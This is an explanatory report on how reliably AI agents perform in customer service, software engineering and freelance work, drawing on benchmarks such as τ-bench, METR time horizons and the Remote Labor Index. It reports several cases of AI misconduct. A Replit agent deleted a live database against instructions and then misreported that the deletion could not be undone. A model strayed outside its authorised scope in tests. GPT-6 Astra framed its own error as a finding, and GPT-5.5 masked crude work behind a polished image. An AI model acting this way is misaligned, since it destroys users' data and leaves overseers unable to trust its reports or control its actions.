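The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves browsing the web and working with files. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the randomness in its answers, so that any remaining variation came from causes such as rounding and server load.

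The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would get a good average.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy after the researchers reword its instructions, divided by its accuracy before. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 72/80 = 0.9, as does one that falls from 40% to 36%. Robustness therefore doesn't measure how accurate an agent was with the original wording.

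The formula for consistency of results takes more explaining. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The variance of a result that can only be success or failure is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

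C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. The table compares two imaginary agents on ten tasks, each run five times.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Eight tasks always succeed, two always fail | Every task succeeds four times in five |
| Successful runs | 80% | 80% |
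| Tasks with at least one success | 80% | 100% |
| Tasks with five successes | 80% | 0% |
| Consistency (C) | 1 | 0.36 |

The two agents would have the same ordinary accuracy score, but only the first fails predictably, like the invoice agent that struggled with handwriting. A company could therefore leave only the first to work unattended, on the eight tasks it does well.

The formula can mislead in two ways. With only five runs, chance makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. More importantly, an agent's score can fall when the agent improves. If the old model never solved a task and the new one solves it half the time, the score on that task falls from 1 to 0. Stronger models keep turning more hard tasks from never solved to sometimes solved, which could explain some of the lack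 of progress on consistency.

### What two years of new models changed

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of customer service may make consistent behaviour easier, since GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

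Every model, including the newest, still produced inconsistent results. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model can attempt a task in more ways.

The agents handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but many had more trouble with reworded requests. This matters because customers phrase the same request in many ways. Someone who writes "end my plan" should get the same result as someone who writes "cancel my subscription." The latest models handled rewording somewhat better.

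Recent models' stated confidence also became noticeably better calibrated, and Anthropic's models did particularly well. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks on which it claims 80% confidence. But calibration isn't enough for deciding what to escalate. An agent that claimed 80% confidence on every task and succeeded on 80% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be no help in finding the failures. Models generally got better at telling their successes from their failures on the airline tasks. On GAIA they did not improve noticeably, and some of the newest models got worse.

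The clearest progress was in safety. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the more independently an agent acts, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may help an employee who approves each reply, but the researchers would not accept it as an autonomous system. That seems right for refunds and cancellations, but less clearly so for questions about opening hours, where customers might tolerate occasional errors if they could easily reach a person.

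### How far to trust the results

The customer service results depend on 26 tasks. The original airline test had 50, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues left those out. When they compared the two versions, agents looked considerably more accurate and better calibrated on the corrected set. On the original set, agents had lost marks for confidently giving right answers that the key marked as wrong.

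An agent that passed all 26 tasks could still fail about 11% of similar tasks, and running each task five times does not change that.

The researchers also tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. A company that added its own checks, such as a fixed rule that calculates refunds, might get much better results from the same model. An AI judge, which can make mistakes, counted the rule violations. Readers pointed out an error in the consistency calculation in an early version of the paper, so figures quoted from that version may be out of date.

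An objection to the whole approach is that a sufficiently capable agent would not need separate measures of reliability. An agent that succeeded at every task on every attempt would be consistent by definition and would have no failures to predict.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability and reliability are independent. A highly capable system can be unreliable, a weaker one can be very reliable within a narrow range, and improving capability does not automatically improve reliability. Their results support the last point for the models they tested. The objection is still correct about the limiting case, because near-perfect accuracy forces consistency up. An agent that succeeded 99% of the time on every task would score 0.96 for consistency, so the two can't be fully independent. But for deciding whether to deploy an agent now, it is more useful to know how close current agents are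 to that limit.

*E-Bench* (July 2026) tested 11 models, some of them newer than any in the Princeton study, on tasks that require several exact changes to the data in a software product. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 58.8% all three times. For GPT-5.5, those last two figures were 83.0% and 57.6%.

Kimi-K3 always solved about 59% of the tasks, never solved about 12%, and solved the remaining 29% on some attempts but not others. If every task had been equally hard, the same average success rate would have meant solving about 98% of them at least once and only 40% every time. A company could in principle identify the first two groups by testing and divide the work accordingly. The third group is harder to deal with, because one successful trial is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

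Companies put customer service chatbots to work before researchers had a demanding public test for them comparable to the DARPA races. Air Canada's chatbot was advising passengers on its own by November 2022. Klarna's assistant began answering most of the company's chats in early 2024, about four months before Yao and colleagues published such a test, τ-bench. In November 2026 Klarna was trying out a second assistant to handle shopping, bookings and everyday administration for a small group of customers. According to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, the assistant drafts replies to customers' emails, but customers approve each one.

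## Software engineering: work that can be tested before it takes effect

A programmer can run new code on a test machine and discard it if it fails, whereas Air Canada's chatbot gave its wrong answer directly to a customer. A software company can therefore get useful work from an AI system that often makes mistakes, provided the company finds most of them before release.

### Devin at its launch and in an office

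In March 2024 a start-up called Cognition presented Devin, an agent that writes and runs code in its own computing environment. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) showed it building a website, fixing bugs and completing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. It also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. This was a large advance on the previous best of 1.96%, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven.

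Staff at Answer.AI, a research company, later spent a month trying Devin on their own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes 20 tasks.

| Kind of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modifying an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

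Devin succeeded at 3 of the 20 tasks (15%), very close to its benchmark score. The match is partly luck, since a sample this small is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 38%. Still, the benchmark figure in the announcement better predicted this result than the videos did.

The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and some tasks that resembled the early successes failed. Devin was also bad at recognising when to stop. When asked to set up several applications in a way the hosting service did not support, it spent more than a day trying and invented features that did not exist. On a separate task, one team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts to build a feature, then gave up and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. The team preferred tools such as Cursor, which let a programmer guide the work step by step.

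These results describe a product from 2024 and say little about the agents of 2026.

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

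The table's January 2026 figures for Anthropic and GitHub, and its Microsoft figure, come from Fortune (2026). Another Fortune (2026) article from the same week gives the range for other businesses. The October 2025 estimate is from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the latest figure is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave his company's figures to investors.

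| Date | Whose code | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google, new code | More than 25% |
| April 2025 | Google, new code | More than 30% |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | About 30% |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, merged code (outside estimate) | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90% |
| January 2026 | Most other businesses | 20–40% |
| January 2026 | Python functions on GitHub, United States | About 29% |
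| May 2026 | Anthropic, merged code | More than 80% |

Amodei's forecast was wrong by a wide margin if he meant all code, and probably wrong about the date if he meant only Anthropic's. In October 2025 he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when his interviewer asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the company's code, he said it was on many teams. Redwood Research thought that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Even the figure for May 2026, eight months after the later of his two deadlines, does not clearly meet his forecast. He was right, though, that the share would rise very quickly at Anthropic, where it had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

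Part of the disagreement is over whether to count only merged code, which a company has accepted into its shared codebase, or also scripts that programmers run once and discard. Redwood Research estimates that including those scripts would have brought Anthropic's share in October 2025 closer to 90%.

None of these figures measures unattended operation. When Pichai gave the figure for October 2024, he said engineers reviewed and accepted the code. Engineers at Anthropic also direct and review much of what Claude writes. Even if AI wrote every line of a company's code, that would still be assisted operation if a person had to approve each line.

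The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much more work gets done. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of an engineer's week, and AI does 90% of the writing without taking any of the engineer's time. The same work then takes 64% of a week, so the engineer gets about 1.6 times as much done. AI can also raise the share by writing code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate of four times as productive, although the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

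### Catching errors before users meet them

Software companies had ways of containing mistakes long before AI wrote any code, because human programmers make so many. A new piece of code usually goes through several checks:

1. Automated tests run the code on inputs with known correct results.
2. Another programmer reads the change and can reject it.
3. The company releases the new version to a small share of users and watches for faults.
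4. If something goes wrong, engineers roll back to the previous version.

Suppose one in ten changes written by an agent is faulty. If the tests catch 80% of the faulty changes and a reviewer catches half of the rest, only one change in a hundred is released with a fault. Testing and review have raised reliability from 90% to 99%, or from one nine to two. If the company releases each change to 1% of its users first and notices the fault there, the other 99% never encounter it.

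The checks also take far less human time than reading every case cited in a legal brief. A programmer can run thousands of tests in minutes and do something else while they finish. Automatic checks also help developers train AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Automatic checks therefore helped models get better at software sooner and let companies use them before they were very good at it.

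One such success was the 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. A port is meant to change a program's language but not its behaviour, so Bun's existing tests could serve as a detailed description of what the new version had to do. Coding agents work well under these conditions because they can quickly find out what they have broken. Few projects start with such a complete specification.

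Tests catch only the problems they were written to check for. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) counted a problem as solved if Devin's code passed unit tests, which check small parts of a program. The Answer.AI team also judged Devin's work by other standards and rejected some of it because it was too confusing to maintain. In another task, Devin produced a colour theme that looked right until a team member tried to change it and found that it did nothing. Tests also offer less protection when the same agent writes both the code and the tests, because a misunderstanding of the request can then appear in both.

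### Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has the best-known measure of progress in software work. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR records the share of attempts that succeed.

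METR fits a logistic curve to these results, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. METR (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes through 80%. A time horizon measures difficulty, and doesn't mean that the agent works alone for that long. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

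Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon dramatically. The table gives METR's estimates for four models, all on version 1.1 of its tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 hours 42 minutes | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 |
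| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | At least 5.2 |

Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 12 hours (its 50% horizon), but an 80% chance only on tasks about a tenth as long (its 80% horizon). Its 50% horizon was twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's, yet its 80% horizon was shorter. Although uncertainty in the estimates could explain that reversal, a buyer who needs dependable work would still do better to compare 80% horizons.

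Even an 80% success rate falls short of one nine, or 90%. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that β is about 0.6. Extending the same curve gives a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. Each further nine would cut the task length to roughly a fiftieth. These figures are extrapolated for illustration, not measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, so the 99% horizon may not stay this short for long.

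Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How far to trust the horizons

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks. The set had only about 230 tasks, and none took a person more than 30 hours, so the curve for a strong model depends on very few long tasks. The uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks.

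The shape of the curve can also make horizon estimates misleading. Opus 4.6 failed some very easy tasks, which flattened the whole curve. When METR counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled.

Time horizons from different versions of the task suite are not comparable. METR (2026) revised its estimates for many models when it introduced version 1.1 in January. GPT-5's estimate rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed.

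The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. But some doublings are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did a new analysis of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

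The more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it compares the model with someone new to the project. An experienced employee who knows the codebase might finish much sooner on a task that takes a newcomer two hours. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It expects time horizons to vary greatly between fields, and they have been a poor fit for freelance work.

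In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues from internal data released by OpenAI and Google that agents handle much shorter tasks in those companies than the benchmarks suggest. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon, the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Staff may also give agents harder requests as they learn to trust them, which would hold down the measured horizon even while the models improved. His comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt that the benchmark shows what agents can do unattended, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models are improving.

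METR took up part of this criticism in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported results from a broader set of tests. According to Newsroom America, these included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful.

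### When review cannot keep up

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading other people's changes, reading eight times as much with the same care would take a full working day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

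People still need to review Claude's work on the most open-ended tasks and correct a good deal of it. At Anthropic, 76% of Claude's sessions on these tasks succeeded without correction in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Claude also judged which sessions succeeded, so the true figure could be different.

Claude now does part of Anthropic's code review, reading proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. That makes it a useful extra check, but it would have missed most of the bugs. Anthropic describes these bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code, and Claude may be worse at noticing errors in code that it wrote itself.

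METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw no evidence in November 2026 of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in capabilities. This counts against the idea that review was already holding the company back, but it doesn't settle whether the review was careful, because a company can also keep up by reviewing work less closely.

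### Actions that take effect at once

Tests and review protect users from bad code, but an agent with access to live systems can do harm without releasing any code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create programs by describing them. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrote that he could not undo the deletion. Lemkin restored the data anyway. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones.

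Nothing in the system enforced Lemkin's instruction to the model. An agent without permission to alter the live database could not have deleted it, however badly it misunderstood him. A back-up made the error reversible, but the agent gave him wrong information about that too, and a less persistent customer might have believed it.

More capable models do not necessarily remove this risk. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent could fix a bug correctly and still open files or contact systems without permission. Testing the finished code would not reveal this, so companies also need to limit and record what the agent does while it works.

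Cognition demonstrated its coding agent Devin in March 2024. By July 2025, agents such as Replit's could change live systems without a person approving each action. In late 2026, AI was writing most of the new code at Anthropic, while people still set the goals and controlled the research.

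## Freelance and office work: whole assignments judged by professional standards

Coding agents are useful despite their mistakes because test suites make their work easy to check, but no test suite can establish whether a logo, a floor plan or a market report is good enough for a client to pay for. This has not made forecasts about office work any more cautious. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that during the year "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, went further in February 2026, telling the Financial Times that most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months".

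The deadline for Altman's forecast was the end of 2025. By then agents had joined the workforce in a loose sense, because companies were using them to write code and answer customers. There was much less evidence that they had materially changed what companies produced, at least outside software, though Altman had said only that this "may" happen. Suleyman's deadline falls between February and August 2027. His forecast is also harder to meet, because a task is fully automated only if nobody has to check the result.

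### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this work AI could already do. The researchers, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already been paid to do. Each project includes a written brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished work. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

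Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on freelance projects. An agent gets the brief and the files and has to return finished work. Human judges compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The researchers first tried detailed marking schemes, but an agent could satisfy every item, particularly in design, and still produce unprofessional work, so three evaluators now judge each result as a whole and vote.

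The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but the best agent at the time passed only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them (0.975² + 0.025²), nearly always because both had marked a failure. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators agree on close cases, which are probably more common now that agents pass many more projects.

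The index also compares each agent with one professional's finished work and does not measure how often humans succeed. A second competent freelancer with the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first, so even an adequate human might score well below 100%. However, the projects are easier than real commissions in one respect, because real clients often leave things out of their briefs. The freelancers who had done the work supplied the briefs for these projects, and the researchers made sure that they contained everything needed.

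Outsiders can't easily check the grading because the researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private so that AI companies cannot train on them. In its review of the Remote Labor Index, the research institute Epoch AI gives the verdict "Not enough info".

### From six projects to 99

The best automation rate has risen very quickly. The numbers of projects below are calculated from the published rates.

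| Date | Best agent | Set-up | Projects passed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | Up to $30 per project | 6 of 240 | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with a critic, up to $150 per project | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 (reported) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Budget not reported | 99 | 41.3% |

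The failures at launch were mostly basic. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, including childlike drawings, and incomplete work in 35.7%, such as videos that stopped too early. By July the errors had become less obvious. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were carelessly made, and a client would still have rejected it.

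The November score of 41.3% is less certain than the July score of 15.8%. Scale Labs' leaderboard confirms the July score, but the November one comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article on the leaderboard of 10 November. All five scores in the article correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, as real leaderboard scores should. If the November score is right, chance could shift it by about six percentage points either way, which would still leave Fable 5.2 far ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), which are one project apart.

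*AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, published by The Decoder, gives Fable 5's July score as 16.1%, but the leaderboard lists 15.8%. The leaderboard figure is the better one to use because it matches 38 passes out of 240, while no whole number of passes gives 16.1%.

### How much of the rise came from better models

The agents also had more help and larger budgets in July than at launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, using a tool to view the screen and click. A second agent, the critic, reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

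The Center found that the critic improved results, but it did not rerun the older models in the new set-up. The rise from 4.2% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better conditions, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which both ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 4.8 passed 20 projects and Fable 5 passed 38. Fable 5's larger budget was meant to offset its higher prices, so most of that difference probably came from the model, though some may have come from the extra money.

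The jump in November is harder to explain. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, and the next version more than doubled that. The model may have improved that much, but without knowing the budget and scaffold, nobody can tell how much they contributed.

The Center says that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon be able to do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The first claim fits the record, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, or about four doublings, in just over a year. But as Welingelichte Kringen points out, a percentage can't keep doubling. One more doubling would bring the score to 83%, and another would exceed 100%. The remaining projects may also be the hardest.

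### Epoch's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, and got a much less encouraging result. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored each task against a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

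The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

Models that score 65% on a rubric may still rarely meet every requirement of an assignment. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. It will meet all ten in about 1% of attempts. If it meets each requirement 90% of the time, it will meet all ten in 35% of attempts, and if it meets each 99% of the time, it will meet all ten in 90% of attempts. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why rubric scores can rise for a long time before anyone can use the work unchecked, and why the work may then become usable quickly.

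Some of the errors were also hard to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models under test too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and a manager who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it. Fable 5.1 made a more visible mistake. It produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's house style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on work that needed judgement.

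Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

The October results are less at odds with the Remote Labor Index than they seem. Fable 5.1 passed 17.9% of the freelance projects, and a model with that success rate would fail 11 tasks in a row about one time in nine. Fable 5.2's results are harder to reconcile, since it reportedly passed 41.3% of the freelance projects. The most likely explanation is that Epoch's tasks require models to gather context and work out unstated preferences from examples, while the freelance briefs contain all the necessary information. Requiring a score of 100% on a rubric may also be stricter than comparing the output with one person's work, which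 could itself have small faults.

Epoch's choice of tasks also makes a negative result more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will be left with only the tasks AI can't do. This makes sense if Epoch wants to know which tasks still need its staff, but the results don't measure the share of its work that AI can do.

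How well AI performs against professionals depends heavily on the tasks chosen. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that experts compared the work of models and people without knowing which was which. An enhanced version of GPT-5 matched or beat the professionals just over 40% of the time, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace*. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.7%. The GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, slides and spreadsheets, and they supply all the context at the start, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve video, sound or 3D models and require many files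 that fit together. OpenAI acknowledged that real tasks are rarely so clearly defined. It has since built a second version of GDPval with longer workflows, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Why 41% of projects is not 41% of the work

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the source of most of its projects. It excludes work that involves physical labour, a long wait for results or dealing with clients, and most office jobs include plenty of client contact. The automation rate also gives every project equal weight, whatever its length or price. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so if Fable 5.2 had passed only the 99 cheapest, they would have been worth at most $19,800, or 14% of the total value of $143,991. The true share is probably higher, since the July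 models did no worse on longer projects, but it can't be calculated from the automation rate alone.

A bigger problem is that clients don't know in advance which 41 of every 100 projects will succeed. The table shows what this could cost a firm with 100 projects that freelancers would do for $200 each. It assumes the AI costs $50 per attempt, checking each result costs $20, and a freelancer redoes every failure from scratch.

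| Arrangement | AI attempts | Checking | Freelancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers do everything | – | – | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The firm knows which 41 projects the AI can do | $2,050 | – | $11,800 | $13,850 |
| The AI tries everything and a person checks it | $5,000 | $2,000 | $11,800 | $18,800 |
| The AI tries everything and nobody checks | $5,000 | – | – | $5,000, but 59 clients get bad work |

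The firm saves 31% if it can pick out the failures in advance. Otherwise, it saves 6% and still needs someone to look at every project. Only the second arrangement comes close to automating 41% of the work.

In the third arrangement, the firm saves money only if an attempt and a check together cost less than 41% of the freelancer's price, or $82 on a $200 project. If the attempt reached Fable 5's limit of $150 per project, the firm would lose money even if checking were free. On a $2,000 project the threshold is $820, so the firm might easily save money, provided that checking a large project doesn't take too long. Many attempts would also cost less than the limit, and prices are falling.

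The example understates how useful AI can be, because a failed attempt may still be a useful draft. A designer might fix a nearly correct floor plan in an hour instead of drawing a new one in five. This is still assisted operation, though, and the designer has to find the mistakes before fixing them.

### Picking out the failures

Giving AI only the short jobs does not seem to be a way to avoid checking everything in freelance work, though it should help in software, where METR finds that success falls as tasks take people longer. The Center for AI Safety grouped freelance projects by how long they had taken a professional and found that the July models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Agents still could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

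Sorting jobs by type of work is more promising. Scale Labs found that the early successes were concentrated in sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval. Agents had more trouble keeping several files consistent. For example, a house's design changed from one 3D view to the next. A firm could accept only sound-effects jobs, measure the success rate, and perhaps find it high enough to stop checking each one. It would need to measure each type of work separately, with enough repeated attempts to be sure of the rate, because an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time.

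This may become harder as models improve. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its launch, judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but its weaknesses there are no longer simple errors or false statements, so they are harder to describe. A firm that can't describe a weakness will struggle to write a rule that keeps the affected work away from the agent.

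The firm could also use another AI system to check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened both deliverables in the relevant programs and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it matched human judges on four older models, which had passed 3.3% of projects between them. They then tried it on two newer models. The last column is calculated from their results.

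| Model | Passed by human judges | Passed by the automated judge | Share of the automated judge's passes that people would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | At least 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | At least 56% |

The automated judge overstated the newer models' scores by a factor of two to three. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so researchers can use it to track progress. But a firm that relied on it to approve work would send out more bad projects than good ones.

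The Center's explanation is that checking the work takes the same skills as doing it. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it, and current agents are poor at operating such software. As AI models get better at making work look finished, the gap between how it looks and how good it is may grow, unless the judges improve just as quickly.

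Human judges could also miss such errors, since they have a fixed amount of time for each project. But the commercial risk is greater with an automated judge, because the same kind of system produces the error and approves it.

### How firms limit their agents

Many firms have responded by giving agents less to do. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025), Melissa Pan, Negar Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 cases in detail. They found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Builders named reliability as their biggest difficulty.

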